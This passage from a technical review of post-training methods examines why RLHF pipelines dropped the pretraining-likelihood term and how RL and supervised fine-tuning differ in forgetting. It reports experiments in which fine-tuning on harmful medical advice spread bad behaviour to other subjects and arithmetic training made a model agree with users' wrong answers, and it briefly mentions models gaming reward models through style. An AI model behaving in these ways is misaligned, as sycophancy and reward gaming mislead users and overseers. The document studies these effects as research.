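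Kim and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of selecting data, not with replay, weight averaging or PPO-ptx. The three scores also could not be used directly to choose training data for PPO, which trains on the model's own responses instead of preference pairs.

### Mixing in old data or penalizing divergence on it

A small set of old data can be used in training either as extra text to learn from or as text on which to measure the KL divergence. *Selective Generalization*, a study by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues posted on an online forum, compared the two directly, with the aim of preserving good behaviour rather than skills. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model behave badly on other subjects too, and tried to confine the damage to medicine using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses.

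Mixing these examples into the training data made the model's behaviour on other subjects slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The two best trade-offs came from DPO on pairs of good and bad responses and from a KL penalty that kept the model's outputs on the same 300 examples close to the original model's.

A likely reason is that the model had not written the examples itself, so the next-token loss pulls it towards their wording from the first step. A KL penalty against a frozen copy of the model starts with zero value and zero gradient, so it acts only once the model begins to change. It also compares the probabilities of every possible next token, which gives more information per example than the one token that comes next in the text.

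By the same reasoning, a variant of PPO-ptx could measure the KL divergence on pretraining passages instead of their log-likelihood. At the start of training, this variant would not have the noise that makes PPO-ptx need so many passages. Of the experiments described so far, the GRPO study that penalized drift on the problem statements comes closest to this.

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2B Gemma model on arithmetic dialogues in which the user was always right, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Gradient projection gave the best result, but with large uncertainty across six random seeds.

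They also used a toy task to test how well a small amount of old data protects a model from forgetting. They first trained Gemma on a rule that assigned colours to points, depending on a trigger word from one of seven categories. They then retrained it to reverse the rule only for words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples for one word from another category mostly restored accuracy only on that word. Adding five words from a category also improved accuracy on the rest of that category, and for most categories the improvement spread to others.

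PPO-ptx is less prone to this kind of overfitting because its pretraining passages rarely repeat, but overfitting is likely if a developer replaces them with a few hundred demonstrations.

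## Why many later pipelines leave the term out

The main published evidence that developers moved away from the pretraining term comes from Lambert, a co-author of the open post-training recipes Tülu 3 and TMax. He lists pretraining gradients among a group of extra terms, most of which developers added for one setup and dropped in the next generation of models. The open-source libraries fit this account, since OpenRLHF deleted its setting for the term and Swift and verl do not list one. Developers have explained some of these choices, but most of the possible reasons are inferences.

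### What the recipes document

| Recipe | Extra likelihood term during reinforcement learning | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Pretraining text | 0.02 |
| Qwen (2023) | Pretraining text | 0.04 |
| Safe RLHF (2023) | Demonstrations | Yes |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None mentioned | Removed |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | None mentioned | None |
| TMax (2026) | None mentioned | 0 |

The last three rows follow Lambert, who discusses these pipelines' KL penalties but does not say whether they mixed in any pretraining text. Developers who removed the KL penalty, which takes little compute, probably did not keep a pretraining term, which takes more, but this is a guess.

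If a team doesn't mention the term, that is generally weak evidence that it didn't use it. Companies choose what to publish, and for closed models they may publish nothing about the training objective. Even the Qwen team, which did use pretraining text, didn't publish the coefficient. A team's statement that it used the term isn't conclusive either, because the OpenRLHF setting for it had no effect on training. Some researchers still include the term, such as Pandit and colleagues, who computed it on demonstrations in 2025.

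### Missing data and extra training time

Some developers have cited lack of access to the pretraining data. Dai and colleagues, Pandit and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues all used demonstrations instead because they didn't have the original text. Anyone who fine-tunes another company's model is likely to have this problem. Public web text could replace the missing data, and the experiments with approximate replay in supervised fine-tuning suggest that it would preserve some skills. But missing data can't explain the choices of companies that pretrain their own models, such as Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

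Longer training is a possible reason for leaving the term out, but this is an inference. Ouyang and colleagues found that the term doubled training time, not that anyone dropped it for that reason. The extra time may also matter less for reasoning models. InstructGPT used up to 16,000 tokens of pretraining text for a response of at most about 1,000 tokens. For a 6,000-token response, the same text adds fewer than three tokens per response token, and the model can process them much faster than it can generate the response. Tuning γ may take more time than processing the extra text.

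### The KL penalty, kept and then dropped

The Qwen team reported that the KL penalty alone was enough outside code and mathematics. A developer with a similar result would have had little reason to add pretraining text for skills other than those two.

Developers have since simplified the KL penalty too. Lambert writes that the first work on RLHF for language models, in 2019, adjusted the penalty's coefficient β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target. Each update changed β by a tenth of the relative gap between the divergence and the target, with the gap capped at 20%, so a divergence 50% above the target raised β by 2%, and 35 such updates doubled it. As a result, runs with different random seeds ended up with about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. Developers later went back to a small fixed β, and many recipes that reward checkable answers now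 have no KL penalty at all.

The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". The TMax team, which trained agents to work in a command-line terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0 in the final recipe.

Lambert also explains why the penalty for moving away from the starting model is less useful for agents that call tools. Their responses can run to more than 20 turns. One program generates them while another updates the weights, and small numerical differences between the two add up. The model in training can then differ from the one that wrote the responses, but PPO's ratio depends on accurate probabilities from both. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and did not occur below 5. The penalty does little to correct this mismatch, and pretraining text would not do much either.

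Some recipes now ignore tokens on which the two models disagree too much. One of them, DPPO, measures disagreement by the change in a token's probability, whereas PPO's clip depends on the ratio. The clip would limit a token that goes from 0.001% to 0.01%, a ratio of 10, but not one that goes from 50% to 60%, a ratio of 1.2, even though the second change in probability is much larger.

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested removing the KL penalty in *Self-Aligned Reward*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, either with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 or without the penalty. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 41.48% before training, 53.37% with the penalty and 53.97% without it. The largest difference on any benchmark was about 2 points and favoured training without the penalty. The penalty was already weak, so removing it was a small change. The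 benchmarks also test only mathematics, which the model trained on, so the results don't show whether removing the penalty makes the model forget other skills.

The second experiment, in *Retaining by Doing*, did measure other skills and used a stronger penalty, 0.05. Removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on following instructions. The paper also found that divergence from the starting model accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting (a correlation of 0.52), compared with 96% in *RL's Razor*.

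### Larger models

In Anthropic's RLHF study, the 13B and 52B models improved on nearly all tests without pretraining gradients, which gave developers of large models a reason to leave the term out. Other companies may have acted on this result, but that is an inference.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 trained models with the checkpoints from which training started, and also found that larger models generally forgot less. But the largest InstructGPT model lost more than the smaller ones on SQuADv2 and translation. Harmon and colleagues also cite a study of repeated fine-tuning by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse with size. A developer would therefore still have to measure forgetting, even in a large model.

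### The move to DPO

Many developers replaced PPO with DPO, so they no longer had a PPO update to add the PPO-ptx term to. This explanation is also inferred, and it is somewhat weak because a likelihood term can be added to DPO too.

DPO may even need one more. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

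The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 15, the difference is 10. With β at 0.1, the loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the preferred response has become about 148 times less probable.

Lambert describes a 2024 method by Pang and colleagues that adds a log-likelihood loss on the preferred response:

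$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The added supervised loss, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the preferred response probable in absolute terms as well as relative to the rejected one. A developer could add a loss on pretraining text to DPO in the same way. DPO can also lower scores on general benchmarks, and such a term might reduce the drop. When Kim and colleagues trained a Llama model on all of the harmlessness pairs, its average on general benchmarks fell by 5.4 points.

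### Rewards that train mathematics and code

In the Qwen report, the pretraining gradient seemed useful mainly for code and mathematics. Many recipes now train these skills directly by rewarding correct answers or programs that pass tests, so a separate term to protect them may be unnecessary. This reason is also inferred, but it fits the evidence fairly well. For example, GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69% to 85% in experiments by Han and colleagues.

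Checkable rewards may also do less damage to performance on other tests. Lambert writes that they are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. A model can raise its score from a reward model by writing in a style that the reward model scores highly, and this can lower its scores on other tests. Most differences in style don't affect an answer checker's result.

Neither kind of reward directly protects skills outside the training prompts, so the case for leaving out earlier training text depends on whether reinforcement learning itself tends to preserve those skills.

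### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

*Retaining by Doing* tested this by training instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), answering exam questions (MMLU), and combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). In the GRPO runs, correct responses received a reward of 1 and incorrect ones received 0. The supervised runs used correct responses written by a larger Llama model.

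After training, the team measured the gain on the target task and the average loss on the other tasks, which also included competition mathematics and two safety tests. The results for the two larger models are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | Task trained | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
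| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In five of the six cases, GRPO barely reduced the model's performance on other tasks. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that the team ran without an advantage estimate, produced smaller gains on the new task than GRPO but also caused little forgetting in most cases. General conversation ability also changed little under GRPO. The Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 41.6% before training and between 41.2% and 43.1% after GRPO, compared with 0% after supervised training on Countdown.

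The team attributes the difference to on-policy data, meaning responses written by the model being trained. These consist mostly of tokens to which the model already gave high probability, so reinforcing them should require fairly small changes to the model. An expert's response may contain many tokens to which the model gave very low probability, and making those likely can change the model much more.

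A simulation with bell curves roughly illustrates this. The model's distribution has a large peak for old knowledge and a smaller one that has to move to a new target. Supervised training stretches the small peak towards the target and also takes probability away from the old peak. By the time the model covers 90% of the target, its overlap with the old peak has fallen by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moves the small peak and leaves the old one mostly unchanged. With only one peak, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64). The team considers two peaks closer to a real language model, which handles many kinds of input differently.

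But InstructGPT's PPO also trained on the model's own responses, and its largest model still lost 18 points on SQuADv2. Several differences could explain this:

- InstructGPT's reward came from a learned model of human preferences, and the rewards here came from an answer checker.
- These models had already been through supervised fine-tuning and alignment, so any skills lost in those stages were missing from the baseline.
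- The IFEval runs trained on about 130,000 responses, roughly half as many as InstructGPT's.

The experiments support leaving out the pretraining term when the reinforcement learning stage is short and its rewards can be checked. They are weaker evidence for leaving it out when a model is trained mainly on human preferences.

### Recall of facts

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of CHORD, studied whether training for reasoning makes a model lose factual knowledge. They compared eight pairs of released models, each an instruction-tuned model and its reasoning counterpart, on questions that depend more on knowledge than on logic. In one test, MedConceptsQA, the model has to identify what a medical code stands for.

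Reasoning models usually did better. With a prompt that asked for only the final answer, DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% of the medical codes right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%. With a prompt that told the models to work down the hierarchy of codes first, the scores were 71.7% and 79.2%. DeepSeek-V3 had evidently learned many of the answers but did not produce them without the instruction to use the hierarchy.

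For Qwen2.5-32B, the team also tested the base model on the medical codes:

| Version | Answer only | Prompt to work through the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 40.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 50.5% |

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because companies may also have trained the two models in a pair differently in other ways. So Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions it could not answer about rare facts, which had probably never appeared in its pretraining data. Then they tested it on common facts that involved different kinds of relation and that it had also failed to recall. Any improvement would have to come from better retrieval.

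| Training method | Accuracy on the common facts |
|---|---|
| SFT on the given answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on correct responses from the starting model | 2.40% |
| GRPO on responses from the starting model | 3.37% |
| GRPO with responses refreshed once per epoch | 7.69% |
| SFT on correct responses refreshed for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO with responses refreshed for every update | 10.1% |

The model recovered more facts when it trained on fresher responses of its own, and GRPO had no clear advantage over supervised training on equally fresh responses. This agrees with the findings on forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. But the test contained only facts that the model had failed to recall, so accuracy on it could not fall. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can bring facts back, but not whether the model lost others in the process.

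### Where forgetting still appears

An average score can hide forgetting. If a model forgets 10% of the answers it knew and learns the same number of new ones, its accuracy stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared each answer before and after training, on 12 public benchmarks. They also corrected for lucky guesses. If $F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, $k$ the number of options, and $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ the accuracies before and after, the corrected measure is

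$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\ 0\right)$$

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right. Then $F$ is 10%, the correction is 2% and the result is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which its formula does not produce.)

Most training stages caused low to moderate forgetting. Forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, even when mathematics and logic improved a lot. A pretraining term might still help with these subjects, because web text covers them and answer checkers rarely reward them. However, the study doesn't separate supervised from reinforcement training on reasoning, so it can't show which caused the forgetting.

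Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with GRPO, forgot a lot in many categories. When the team looked at its answers, they found this was mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Models trained on narrow sets of code solutions also forgot a lot, partly because they put their answers inside programs or gave a number where the test expected a letter. As with InstructGPT's scores on DROP, some of the measured forgetting reflects the form of the answers.

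Weight averaging did not reliably help either. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of trained models with those of their starting checkpoints, and for two of the three models, even a small share of the old weights worsened performance.

What the reward favours also matters. Han and colleagues tested their models on LogicBench, a set of logic questions not used in training. Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, scored 66.0% before training and 67.6% after GRPO with a reward for correct answers. When the reward also favoured short responses, it scored 51.0% with one formula and 49.8% with another. All these runs used the KL penalty of 0.001, which did not prevent the drop. The model may have kept the ability but stopped writing out enough steps, since its responses became about a third to a half shorter.

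Reasoning training can also make easy recall worse. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 to trace two patent codes up to the category they share. On the shortest paths, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 on path accuracy and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.725. DeepSeek-R1 did better on longer paths. There were only 20 questions at each length, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

The simulation in *Retaining by Doing* suggests another limit, because reinforcement learning also started to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. Among the real experiments, Llama on IFEval had the largest loss under GRPO and was also the one where the KL penalty seemed to matter.

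### How the RLHF Book presents the term

Researchers still disagree about how much protection pretrained skills need, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes it as contested whether reinforcement learning erodes them. That paper also combines supervised and reinforcement learning, but to teach skills rather than to protect existing ones. It keeps separate Adam statistics for the two losses and averages the resulting updates. Adam largely cancels the scale of each loss, so this avoids having to choose a coefficient such as 27.8 to balance two gradients in different units.

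The RLHF Book, the online textbook that accompanies Lambert's course, covers the term in its material on regularization. The lecture for that chapter is mostly about the KL penalty, the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning, and the mismatch between the model that writes responses and the one in training. It lists the term in a single entry under other ways to control training, next to the likelihood loss for DPO and a change to the reward model's loss in Llama 2. The entry gives the formula and InstructGPT's reason for adding the term. Lambert calls most of the entries "scaffolding" that developers add to stabilize one setup.
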